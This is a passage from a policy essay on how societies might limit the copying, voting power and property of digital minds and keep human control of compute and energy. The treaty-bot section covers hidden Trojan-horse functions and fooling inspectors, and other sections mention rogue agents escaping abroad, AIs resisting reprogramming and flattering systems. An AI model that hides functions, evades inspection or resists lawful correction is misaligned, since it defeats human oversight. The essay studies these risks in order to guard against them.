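A digital majority could similarly take land through taxes. The nineteenth-century economist Henry George wanted governments to tax away nearly all the rental value of land, because landowners had done nothing to create that value. Critics of the argument from property law imagine AIs that agree with him. A flat with room for several hundred server racks would then be taxed as if it were full of them.

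The household from the earlier example of human and digital investors shows how quickly this could happen. After ten years it can spend 619 a year, and it needs 8 for everything except land. The land needed for its home and food would cost 2,160 a year to rent. If it owns this land outright, it can stay there and become richer every year. But a 28% tax on the land's rental value would take almost all of the remaining 611. The tax would apply equally to every owner, and no digital investor would regard it as theft. Korinek and Stiglitz proposed taxing land to support people, but the same tax would ruin people if the government spent the money on data centres.

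Defenders of property law reply that people can invest in funds that grow with the economy and pay the tax from the returns. This would work for people who saved most of their income, but not for the household in the example, whose wealth grew much more slowly than land prices. Defenders also argue that AIs would hesitate to tax others off their land, because a later majority might do the same to them. Digital minds that owned a lot of land would object to such a tax. But retired emulations, whom Hanson counts on as allies, need little space and could easily afford it, so they would share people's interest in preventing theft but not in keeping farmland cheap.

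Ordinary deadlines could be just as harmful. A month's notice feels like 83 years to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. Digital legislators might reasonably shorten it to what feels like a month to them, which is about 43 minutes on the clock. A human owner who was asleep when the notice arrived could lose her house before she woke up. If the law gave land to anyone who had openly occupied it for ten years, and counted those years as the occupier experienced them, a mind running at that speed would qualify in less than four days.

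A legal system can also stop recognising a kind of property for moral reasons. Under Assadi's proposal, for example, people would no longer own AIs, a change he compares to the end of slavery. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 without compensating most slaveholders, who had counted the people they enslaved among their most valuable assets. This was right, and owners of land and factories did not conclude that they would be next. Digital minds might come to believe, for the reasons discussed earlier, that it was equally wrong for a few people to own land that could support millions of lives. They could then abolish large human landholdings and keep every other kind of property secure.

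A constitution could protect people by exempting their homes and farms from land taxes and giving them longer deadlines. But the law would then treat people and digital minds differently, which Hanson advises against because it makes the distinction between them more obvious.

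## Limits on copying and voting

Exempting people's homes from land tax would protect people by treating them as a separate class of owner. A constitution could instead regulate fast copying, which makes digital minds so hard to live with, and apply the same rules to anyone who could do it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest rules for creating new minds and for dividing votes among copies. Bostrom and Shulman add that a welfare system open to digital minds would need limits on reproduction in the short run, whereas one for humans would need them only in the very long run. Neither paper gives figures, but the hardware prices used earlier are enough for rough estimates.

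### Bonds and permits

Under one proposal, anyone who wants to create a mind must first deposit a bond large enough to meet its needs. If the mind loses its job, the bond pays for its hardware and power, so it needn't die or apply for public money. A digital mind on today's hardware costs about $7,200 a year to run. A deposit of $240,000 would cover that cost forever if it earned 3% interest above inflation.

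The bond would also slow copying. A copy that earns $100 an hour pays for its $30,000 chip in 12.5 days. With the bond, the creator needs $270,000, which takes the copy 16 weeks to earn. A population that financed its own growth would therefore take nine times as long to double.

The bond would be smallest when growth was fastest. In the earlier example of human and digital investors, capital earned 100% a year. At that rate, a deposit of $7,200 would cover a mind's upkeep and hardly delay the next copy. When returns later fell to 3%, the same deposit would pay only $216 a year. Regulators would have to assume low future returns from the start, and creators would complain that the bond was far too large.

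Creators could also understate what a copy needs. Because running costs fall roughly in line with speed, the bond for a mind at a thousandth of human speed would be only $240. A creator could register a copy at that speed and run it at full speed while it had work. If the copy lost its job, it would experience only about a month of life in the next 80 years. Or the creator could alter the copy slightly so that it was content to be deleted when its work ended, and claim that it had no future needs. The law would have to set a minimum speed and a minimum standard of living that creators could not avoid by altering the copy. It would also have to keep the bond when a mind died, because a refund would reward the creator for getting rid of it.

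Moving abroad would be easier still. A company could make its copies in a country that required no bond and sell their work over the internet. The first country could refuse these copies welfare, but their work would still push down its wages unless it taxed or banned imported digital labour.

Even an honest bond doesn't limit the total number of minds. A rich lineage could pay for a billion minds and bid for all the land it wanted. Permits would limit the number directly. If a country had 100 million digital minds and issued enough permits for 3% growth, it would have 103 million a year later, compared with about 410 billion if the population doubled every month.

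How the government distributed the permits would affect which kinds of mind multiplied. If owners could trade them, the lineages that earned the most per copy would buy most of the permits, and a lineage that spent nothing on people would have the advantage described earlier. If every mind received the same ration and couldn't sell it, all lineages could grow at the same rate, and selection for selfishness would be much weaker. But rationing would stop a brilliant surgeon from making more copies than a mediocre one.

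A permit to keep one mind running would be dangerous for obsolete minds. They would already risk eviction, and if permits were scarce, deleting a mind would free a valuable permit as well as a chip. A permit to create one mind, which nobody could reuse after that mind's death, would remove this extra incentive to delete minds.

### Dividing one vote among many copies

Suppose a country of a million human voters is deciding whether to keep the tax exemption for human homes. The humans vote 520,000 to 480,000 in favour. Ada, a digital mind with one vote, opposes the exemption. If every copy has a vote, she can defeat it by making 40,000 copies of herself, which brings the votes against to 520,001. At 83 cents an hour, renting their hardware for one day costs about $20 a copy, or $800,000 in all.

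Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator of duplicates might have to share its voting power with them. Ada and her copies would then have one vote between them, and the exemption would survive by 520,000 votes to 480,001. They could hold a private ballot and cast one vote together, or each could cast a 40,001st of a vote, which would be fairer to a copy that had changed its mind.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also warn against giving every running copy a vote, though they think digital beings with moral standing should probably have political representation.

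A minimum voting age would stop Ada from paying to run extra voters for a day, but not from making copies that kept running until they were old enough to vote. If those copies had jobs that covered their upkeep, waiting eighteen years would cost her nothing. She might not even make them for political reasons. A lineage that grew because its members were good accountants would still gain a bloc of votes.

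Vote-sharing works only if officials can recognise a copy. Suppose the law counts two minds as copies when they share at least 95% of their stored data. Ada could replace 6% of each copy's data with different trivia and register 40,000 new individuals. Officials could compare behaviour instead, but she could train the copies to answer a questionnaire differently and still vote the same way. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that AI systems can also merge, and asks whose legal obligations would survive. It is similarly unclear whether two voters who merge would have one vote or two.

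People who run blockchains, shared digital ledgers whose users sometimes vote on the rules, already worry about one person posing as many voters. Some systems check that each human is unique using fingerprints, other bodily features or social connections. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that these checks don't work for AI agents, which have no bodies and cost almost nothing to duplicate. It suggests identifying agents by features of their underlying models, statements from their operators or money they deposit, but finds that no current standard guarantees that each AI voter is a separate entity. Requiring deposits would also let a rich lineage buy votes.

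The law could close the loophole by making every new mind share its creator's vote, however different the two were. That would work well for emulations, because a copy would remember deciding to share its vote. But a company has no vote to share, so an AI system that a company trained from scratch would have none either. Giving each newly trained system its own vote would reopen the loophole, because Ada could pay a company to train 40,000 systems that agreed with her.

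Copies could also vote somewhere else. Ada could send her copies to a neighbouring country that gave every resident mind a vote, wait until they became citizens, and bring them home as immigrants. To stop this, her own country would have to rely on foreign records of each immigrant's ancestry.

Even if copies shared one vote, they could still work as campaigners and officials. If each of Ada's 40,000 copies could legally give a candidate $3,000, together they could give $120 million. Bostrom and Shulman note that campaign finance laws are based on the assumption that people find it hard to coordinate, and may need revising for groups that coordinate easily.

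### Whether a mind without a vote is wronged

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) takes the case for digital voters seriously. It describes an imagined AI system called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Laws and social rules govern her life, but she has no say in them. Her maker doesn't even let her develop her own political views, because it wants a product that won't offend any users.

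Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a system might deserve the vote even if it had no feelings. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that full and equal membership of society depends on two capacities. One is a sense of justice, and the other is a conception of the good, which is roughly the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. They argue that neither capacity requires subjective experience, so a system with both would be entitled to full political rights. They don't think present AI systems have these capacities, and expect that engineers would have to build them in deliberately.

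They also doubt that AI systems should live under exactly the same terms as people, because the two differ in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to keep existing, and why they would cooperate. This leaves room for vote-sharing, though Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also reject higher and lower grades of person, and a copy with a 40,001st of a vote would have some reason to think its grade was lower. Rawls's two capacities also take time to become evident, so a copy that exists only for polling day has a much weaker claim.

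A society could ban minds made to serve a faction instead of changing how votes count. The ban would be easy to apply to a company that implanted loyalty to a party and kept a record of it. But a party could scan one of its sincerest members and make a million unaltered copies. Inspectors would find no implant, so they would have to prove why the party had chosen her. The society could try to identify partisan minds by how they voted, but it would have to give up the secret ballot.

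A ban on mass-producing factions would also stop engineers from creating a majority to protect people, because a million minds built to defend human property would be a faction too. If the ban exempted minds loyal to the constitution, whoever interpreted the constitution would control which minds could be mass-produced.

### Welfare and illegal copies

A government could offer welfare only to minds whose creation it had authorised. In the earlier example, a fund of $24 billion supported a million people, and a digital mind needed $100 a year. If the government authorised ten million digital minds, supporting all of them would cost $1 billion and leave $23,000 for each person. Unauthorised copies would get nothing, so making them wouldn't drain the fund.

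Officials would still have to decide what to do with an unauthorised copy that ran out of money. Paying for its upkeep would reward its creator, and letting its hardware go to somebody else would kill it. Officials could instead save the copy and stop running it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that storing a human brain would take about 100 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard disks. The copy could wake when someone paid its bond. But it might wait for centuries because of something its creator did, so the government should first try to make the creator pay.

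Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them. The strictest version would give these copies no vote. But the copies would be innocent, like the children whom many legal systems once barred from inheriting because their parents weren't married. Taking away the creator's vote would be fairer, but a creator who controlled a million new voters might happily give up one vote. Dividing the creator's single vote equally among the illegal copies would remove the advantage of making them while still giving the copies some representation.

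### The test of human copying

Shulman and Bostrom judge rules like these by the earlier test of whether we would accept the same treatment for humans. They ask us to imagine that people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Some people would make enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and the welfare system would soon be bankrupt. Societies would probably demand a bond or ration births. If people could also make adult duplicates of themselves, societies would probably change their constitutions so that nobody could win an election by being able to afford the most clones.

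They combine the test with two principles. Substrate non-discrimination is their earlier claim that beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Ontogeny non-discrimination extends this to beings that came into existence in different ways, such as birth or copying.

Both principles concern moral status, and Bostrom and Shulman deny that equal status always requires equal treatment. A hospital may give a scarce drug to the younger of two patients because she would benefit more, even though both matter equally. They think the ease of copying may likewise justify different rules for reproduction.

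A law requiring a bond for creating new minds would pass most easily if it applied the same rule to humans and digital minds. It could let every individual create one mind every 30 years without a bond and require a deposit for each additional one. Two parents with two children would pay nothing, nor would a digital mind that copied itself once in that time. If a million digital minds used only this allowance, they would take 300 years to reach a billion, compared with ten months if they doubled every month. They would still eventually outnumber people because they needn't die, so a government that wanted to prevent this would have to count deaths as well as births.

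Making copies share a vote is consistent with the principle if the original already had one, but sharing is harder to defend for newly trained systems. If a trained system had the same abilities and experience as a voter but had no vote because a company made it, the law would be treating them differently solely because of their origins. The principle allows this only for a practical reason strong enough to justify it to the system itself. Denying votes to illegal copies raises the same difficulty. A rule that gave each human duplicate a full vote but made digital duplicates share one would clearly violate the principle.

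One weakness of the test is that it relies on what ordinary people would accept. In the story about clones, existing voters write the new constitution and the clones have to live under it. A fair test would also require that we accept the rule without knowing whether we would be the original voter or the last of 40,000 copies.

### Why a digital majority would keep the rules

Digital minds might support limits on copying for their own protection. If Ada made 40,000 copies of herself to gain votes, her digital rivals would have to do the same or lose influence, and they would all spend more on copies without gaining any power. Small lineages would have the most to lose, since the fastest copiers would outvote them as well as humans. But digital minds could solve this problem by giving each digital lineage one vote and humans none, so their shared interest in limiting copying doesn't require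 them to preserve the human share of power.

People could try to protect that share by entrenching it, or making it harder to change than ordinary law. A supermajority requirement alone wouldn't delay change for long in a country that counted every copy. Once digital minds had half the votes, monthly doubling would give them two-thirds after one month, 90% after a little over three, and 99% in less than seven. A rule that required the consent of a separate human electorate would be much stronger. Under a similar provision of the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The consent rule would itself need the same protection, or a digital majority could repeal the rule first and the protections afterwards.

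Entrenchment still depends on officials who obey the constitution. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that once machines do most of the work of the police and army, democracy depends on what those machines are loyal to. He thinks they should refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and resist anyone who tries to reprogram them illegally, because otherwise an official could remove their refusal to overthrow the government. This resistance would be dangerous if the machines misunderstood the constitution and treated a lawful correction as an attack. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want several groups in society to supervise automated forces jointly.

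### Countries without limits

A country that perfectly enforced limits on copying could still be outcompeted by one that had none. Suppose the limits slow its economy to one doubling a year, while a rival with a hundredth of its wealth doubles every month. The rival would overtake it in a little over seven months. It could then offer higher returns to investors, build a larger army and attract any lineage that wanted more copies.

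MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this kind of competition to favour governments with the fewest scruples and to tempt more careful ones to lower their standards. They also ask whether a country would have to hand over a rogue AI agent that crossed its border. A digital mind can move abroad as fast as a network can carry its data, so it might be running in another country before a court could issue a warrant.

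Countries with limits could jointly refuse to trade with minds made in breach of their rules. That would work while those countries controlled most of the customers, chips or energy, but it would steadily weaken as the unrestricted economy grew. It would be especially weak in space. Bostrom and Shulman point out that most of the solar system's resources are beyond Earth, so a society that expanded there first could outgrow all the others. They recommend new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty, which bars countries from claiming territory in space.

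### How to build a treaty bot

An agreement between rivals needs an enforcer that all of them can trust. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a treaty bot. It might count copies, check that each had a permit, and apply rules too complicated for an ordinary contract. The same bot could work in every country that signed.

Two parties that distrust each other could build such a bot together. They would agree on the treaty's wording, choose the bot's design and training data jointly, and each have full access to it. Each would look for Trojan horses, hidden functions that make the bot behave differently when it receives a secret signal. Once both had approved the bot, they could keep identical records of it and regularly compare running copies with those records.

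This fails if one party is much better at hiding flaws than the other is at finding them. Suppose the stronger party hides 20 flaws, and the weaker party has a 90% chance of finding each one. The weaker party then has only a 12% chance of finding all 20, and one missed flaw might be enough to disable the bot.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled party inspect it. The more skilled party then can't design in hidden functions that the other couldn't detect, and it is skilled enough to find any that the designer added. But the less skilled party may be unable to build a bot clever enough to do the job. The inspector might also find an honest mistake in the design, say nothing and exploit it later.

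In an agreement with more capable digital minds, people would need to design a bot to police minds that could outthink them, or rely on other AI systems whose loyalty they had already established. They would have a better chance if they built the bot early, while human engineers could still understand how it worked.

The bot would also need computers that neither side had tampered with. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says that chips both sides trust are unlikely to be feasible, because each side would fear that the other's spies had altered the design. Inspecting the hardware would reduce the risk, but someone would have to control access to the hardware.

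*Treaty-Following AI* makes a more modest proposal, in which each government would keep its own AI agents, and these would follow its instructions except when doing so would break a particular treaty. Governments would still have to check that their rivals were using such agents, which might require exposing secrets, and an agent might exploit a loophole in the treaty. The proposal covers agents that work for states, not private owners, so it wouldn't bind an independent digital population. But it could stop a government from ordering its own AI officials to issue more permits than a treaty allowed.

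MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a treaty bot might keep enforcing an agreement even after both parties regretted it. For example, a limit of 100 million minds might suit the hardware of one decade and be disastrous in the next. The parties could give the bot an expiry date, but people might be much weaker when they had to renegotiate. Bostrom and Shulman are less confident that AI would help rivals reach agreements than that it would help enforce them.

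### Human rights in an unfamiliar world

Another LessWrong post, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, criticises Bostrom and Shulman's list as too conservative and too human-centred. It argues that they have tried to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic concepts will no longer make sense. In its account, people value consent and hate servitude because of how their ancestors evolved, but engineers choose what a digital mind wants, and therefore what it would consent to and what would harm it.

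The post imagines AI systems that a Senate campaign has trained to argue with voters online. The candidate loses, but the systems keep posting, with increasingly strained reasons to support him. Training might have made posting so important to them that being removed from the site felt like suffocation. Someone who thought in terms of human rights would ask whether the removal violated their freedom of speech, but a right designed for humans would be a poor guide to how badly it hurt them. The mistake was to create minds that wanted something nobody else wanted. It would also be a mistake to create a million minds whose deepest wish was to vote for one party. Making them share one vote would protect the election, but it might make them miserable.

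The post also gives reasons to doubt that rules of fair exchange would survive a large difference in power. People learned to cooperate with others who could retaliate or return a favour, and have mostly treated weaker species badly. Digital minds that felt no attachment to human ideas of fairness might not care that a constitution had passed a fairness test.

A co-author replied that the list was left over from an abandoned book project. He conceded that analogies with the present probably work poorly, but thought that reasoning from first principles might be just as unreliable, and hoped that using both would help people avoid a fatal mistake. His reply is reasonable for bonds and permits, which depend more on the cost of hardware than on any human concept. The criticism applies more to votes, because elections depend on someone being able to count the voters and on nobody having manufactured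 their opinions.

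## Human ownership and control of compute and energy

Limits on copying and voting only work if officials can count digital minds and tell one from another. Humans could avoid some of this counting and identification by owning all the chips and power stations themselves. A digital mind that owned no hardware and couldn't buy electricity would need a human owner's permission for every copy. Moravec wanted this arrangement for Earth. To protect everyone, though, people who now live on wages would need to own a share, and somebody would have to be able to find the hardware and cut its power.

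### Who would own the machines

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare plans for sharing income once AI systems and robots can do all human work, and rank them by how much control citizens would have over the capital that produces the income. Philanthropy ranks lowest. Each robot owner might keep giving money away to avoid losing the other owners' cooperation, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this.

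A basic income gives citizens slightly more control, since they can vote for the politicians who tax companies and pay out the money. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares in companies and can also govern them as a shareholder. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services. Universal basic capital goes further and gives each citizen her own shares, with their dividends and votes.

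These plans could all pay the same amount. Suppose a country of one million people has machines and companies worth $240 billion, which earn 10% a year, or $24 billion. A 50% tax on those earnings would give each citizen $12,000. So would a public fund that owned half of the capital, or a personal holding of $120,000 in shares. The table shows what a citizen would receive after various changes if the tax rate stayed at 50% and nobody bought more shares.

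| What happens | Basic income from the tax | Dividend from a public fund | Dividend from her own shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Half of the companies move abroad | $6,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| New companies double the country's capital | $24,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| The government stops paying citizens | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |
| She sells her claim and spends the money | Not possible | Not possible | $0 |

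Shareholders keep their dividends when a company moves, provided the new host country lets the money out. But shares in existing companies give their owners no claim on new ones, while a tax can cover both. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring every new company to give some of its shares to citizens, though this would give founders a reason to start their companies elsewhere.

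Personal shares are the hardest for a government to take, because it would have to seize them from a million owners, but they are also the easiest for owners to lose. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling shares, and limits on borrowing against a basic income like those that already apply to American social security. Without a borrowing limit, a citizen could sign away decades of payments for one lump sum. Even a complete ban on selling shares wouldn't stop a digital mind from paying shareholders to vote as it instructed.

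People could instead receive cash and decide whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might not leave that choice to them. Many people would save too little, because they are used to always being able to earn a living. If a few people owned most of the machines, that could also be dangerous for everyone else, so each person who buys shares helps to protect the others. And a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

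Trammell and Ho also consider giving each citizen physical control of particular machines that she owns, through a device that lets her direct them, shut them down or even destroy them. They offer this as an extreme case and warn of immense risks, but it could replace the power to strike, which workers lose when robots take over their jobs. Citizens could shut down their machines instead of withdrawing their labour. If a million citizens each controlled one chip in a data centre, 100,000 of them could stop a tenth of its work. But a company that kept 100,000 spare chips without switches could ignore them. A hacker who stole the codes could shut down everything, and if the chips were running minds with moral status, the strikers might be killing those minds.

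Governments could also tax compute directly. Suppose they charged 10 cents for every hour that a chip like Nvidia's H100 ran, about an eighth of the hourly cost of owning and powering it. A chip that ran constantly would bring in $876 a year. AI chips made in 2025 had roughly the capacity of 13 million H100s, so taxing them would raise about $11 billion a year, or $1.40 for each person alive. Paying everyone $12,000 a year would require about 112 billion H100s.

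Unlike a tax on land, a tax on compute would slow the copying of digital minds, because it would raise the subsistence cost of each one. It would also make computing more expensive for other users, such as hospitals. An hourly charge would encourage companies to use fewer, more powerful chips, and a charge per operation would need constant adjustment as computing became cheaper. If the cost of an operation fell by 30% a year, a fixed charge that started at an eighth of that cost would equal it in about six years. Owners could also move chips abroad to avoid the tax, which they could not do with land.

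### Finding and inspecting the hardware

A government can't tax or switch off a data centre without knowing where it is. Large ones are hard to hide, because a site that draws a gigawatt needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. It is harder to find out who controls a site and what its chips are doing.

In October 2023 President Biden created something close to a national register by ordering companies to report large, tightly connected computing clusters. The threshold was 10^20 FLOP/s, enough for 100,000 minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. European Union rules require data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy and water use to a common database. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations in total, but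 neither these rules nor the US order was written to count running copies.

In 2026, Texas began collecting information about who owns data center projects. Governor Greg Abbott warned that projects could be refused access to the grid if they didn't disclose their owners and finances (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The grid operator contacted 465 projects, and 93% had replied by early November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. If a digital mind secretly controlled a company, these records would probably list a human director instead.

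Tracking individual chips would make it harder to move them to an unregistered site. A chip could hold a secret key and use it to sign replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replied within ten milliseconds couldn't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem nearer without extracting the key and putting it in a device closer to the server. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would have required exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. It was meant to stop smuggling to rival countries and had no provisions on who may own chips at home.

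Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is running. Bostrom and Shulman think society will have to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including private computers. Otherwise someone could imprison, copy or kill a mind without anyone outside noticing. They compare this oversight to child protection services. Ordinary laws, such as those on minimum wages and workplace safety, would also have to apply inside computers once most workers lived there.

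One objection to inspecting computers is the loss of privacy. An official who could read everything on a company's computers could steal its designs, and one who could read a digital mind could learn its private thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital inspector with full access to the machine. The inspector would report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memories of the inspection. If its source code were public, everyone could check how it worked.

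Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets. An official who could choose the questions might ask whether a company's secret formula contained a certain ingredient, and a thousand such questions could reveal most of the formula. The law would have to fix the questions in advance. If the inspector's source code were public, criminals could practise deceiving a private copy. Owners might show the inspector a decoy or hide illegal work with cryptography, which Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge could make some things easier to conceal. If people couldn't understand the inspector's methods, human control of the hardware would depend on a digital mind's honesty.

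A power meter is much cruder, but people can understand it. The earlier figure for Nvidia's B200 chip was 222 watts a mind, so a site that declared 10,000 minds and nothing else should draw about 2.2 megawatts plus cooling. A reading of 100 megawatts would show that the declaration was false. But the meter couldn't distinguish power used to run minds from power used for other computing, such as weather forecasting, and it would become less useful as chips improved. If efficiency rose by 40% a year, the same power could run 29 times as many minds after ten years.

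### Dividing electricity between data centres and homes

Authorities already ration electricity for computing. One example is Texas, which has the country's fastest-growing data-centre market and a grid that is almost separate from those of other states. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect in August 2026. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which runs most of the grid, had received requests for over 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record demand, set in July, was 91 gigawatts.

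A queue that long encourages speculative applications, because a developer can apply in several places and build in one. ERCOT therefore planned to study large projects together in a group called Batch Zero. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most developers had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt site. Under draft rules, a developer who withdrew would get back only 20% of what was left after paying the utility's costs. These deposits discourage developers who aren't serious, but they wouldn't deter a rich digital population.

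Texas had also passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. According to Head Topics' *Texas Enacts Senate Bill 6 to Manage AI Data Center Grid Demand*, the law makes data-centre developers share the cost of grid upgrades, which other customers used to bear. It also provides for shutting data centres down, known as curtailment, in an emergency such as Winter Storm Uri, which led to the largest controlled power cut in American history in 2021. In freezing weather, curtailment matters more to a household than the price of electricity, because a household can't outbid a data centre for the last available megawatt.

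On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid and paused new connections until it was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists the information the state wanted, including each project's water use, public subsidies and "controlling interests". Earlier that summer, Abbott had told regulators to ensure that new data centres lowered residents' bills. In September, he also stopped environmental permits for data centres.

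According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT then sorted the queue, conditionally placing 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in the top tier and 158 totalling 127.9 gigawatts in a second. It left out 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts, about 61% of the capacity it sorted. The top tier alone equals nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand. At the B200's efficiency, and ignoring cooling, that much power could run about 300 million human-speed minds.

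Permits resumed in mid-November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT was due to report its findings on 10 December. Regulators had proposed a standard contract under which a large user would pay the full cost of its connection and a minimum bill based on the power it had reserved. In some circumstances, ERCOT could give unused capacity to someone else.

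The effect of data centres on household bills depends on how much spare capacity the grid has. PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people between Illinois and New Jersey, and pays power stations to be available when demand is high. Its independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year beginning in June 2025. Divided equally, that is about $140 a person, though businesses pay part of it. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in American states where demand grew faster. In those states, more customers were sharing the fixed cost of the wires. A digital population that doubled every few months would soon use up any spare capacity, so PJM is the better guide to its effect on bills.

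Texas shows that officials can still refuse to connect a buyer who is willing to pay. Protests helped bring about the pause on approvals. Both Democrats and Republicans had fought local projects all year over water, pollution and grid stability. In November, Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep the pause until legislators passed stricter laws. Many things decide an election, but politicians in both parties had evidently concluded that voters cared about data centres.

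The pause also might not apply to sites that generate all their own power or lie in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Mondaq advised developers in a hurry to consider ways of starting without ERCOT. A digital population with its own solar panels and batteries could also run without the grid, so a government that wanted to ration the population's electricity would have to control generation as well as the grid.

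In October, campaigners noticed that some data-centre construction permits were still going through the environmental agency's automated filing system despite the governor's order. The agency suspended those permits, shut down the system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to review. It could do this because it still had staff who knew how to process paper forms. This would have been much harder if software had been doing the whole job for twenty years.

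The pause applied only to new connections, so it didn't take power from data centres that were already running. The companies affected were owned by people who could go to court or fund a political campaign. Rationing power would be far harder if a digital population already did most of the work in hospitals, banks and the police, because a cut would stop that work.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments and economies while still formally owning everything. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than votes, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

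A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages soon runs short of money if it neglects schools or provokes a general strike. If data centres later provide 98% of its revenue, it can ignore the same strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and whose rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without depending much on ordinary taxpayers.

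Governments also need people to carry out their orders. A police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator has to avoid antagonising his soldiers' families. Automated police would remove that check, and could predict a protest well enough to stop it before it began. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them, write laws and interpret existing ones.

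People could lose control of compute and energy even if no AI system seeks power. A company that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't. Governments fear falling behind rivals that automate faster. Once people expect machines to take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, which leaves fewer people able to check the machines' work.

This is a serious problem for the ownership schemes, because all of them depend on the state. If people live on a basic income, the government funds them rather than the other way around, which gives it more power over them and leaves them with less power over it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people have to trust the state to make up for what the economy no longer provides. Personal shares don't fully solve the problem, since they are worth something only while courts enforce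 them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human work. But they expect such limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps". The more wealth people give up under a limit, the more anyone can gain by evading it, and countries that obeyed it would fall behind those that didn't. They would like governments to measure the problem, for instance by tracking what share of major company decisions AI systems make and how much money the systems spend unsupervised. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

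Defenders of the argument sometimes use the British monarchy to show how a title can outlast power. Officials still collect tax in the king's name, but he has almost no say over how the government spends it. The comparison is imperfect because kings resisted losing their power. Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded, and his son James II was driven from the throne. If human owners resisted as fiercely, the change might not be gradual.

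### Whether the owners would let it happen

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online. It accepts that wages will disappear but points out that all income then goes to whoever owns the capital. People own it now, and competition gives them no obvious reason to hand over ownership. An owner can let an AI system invest for her unsupervised and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, copying them would push those wages down to subsistence, and people could tax whatever remained.

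This is a good answer as long as AI systems own nothing. Once they can own property, a small group of patient digital investors can overtake much richer people, as the earlier example showed. The answer therefore gives a strong reason to keep ownership human, but it doesn't show that an owner who never checks what her AI system does would remain in charge.

The reply also asks why the most powerful people would allow themselves to lose control. Perhaps dozens of people will run the few governments and companies that lead AI development. If engineers have learned to make AI systems honest, these people can ask the systems what will happen and agree to prevent it. The reply estimates that everyone losing power, even though engineers have made AI systems honest, is about a tenth as likely as either a disaster caused by badly aligned AI or an extreme concentration of human power.

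Critics of this view doubt that heads of large institutions have that much control. A chief executive who refuses to automate may be replaced by one who will. Some leaders might also accept a bargain in which they stay rich for a century and their AI systems take over afterwards. The reply itself describes how the owners' attitudes might change. With about twenty leading AI companies competing, many customers might prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Some might come to think it fair for an AI system to spend money on its own projects. People who disliked this would start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy would shrink even if nobody took anything from them.

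Trammell and Ho think it too fatalistic to assume that governments support only useful people. Every rich country makes large payments to people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. These systems last partly because the rich enforce them on one another. Taxpayers fund the legal system that punishes tax cheats, and they keep funding it because they would be punished too if they stopped. But digital taxpayers, like Hanson's emulations, wouldn't expect to become human pensioners themselves.

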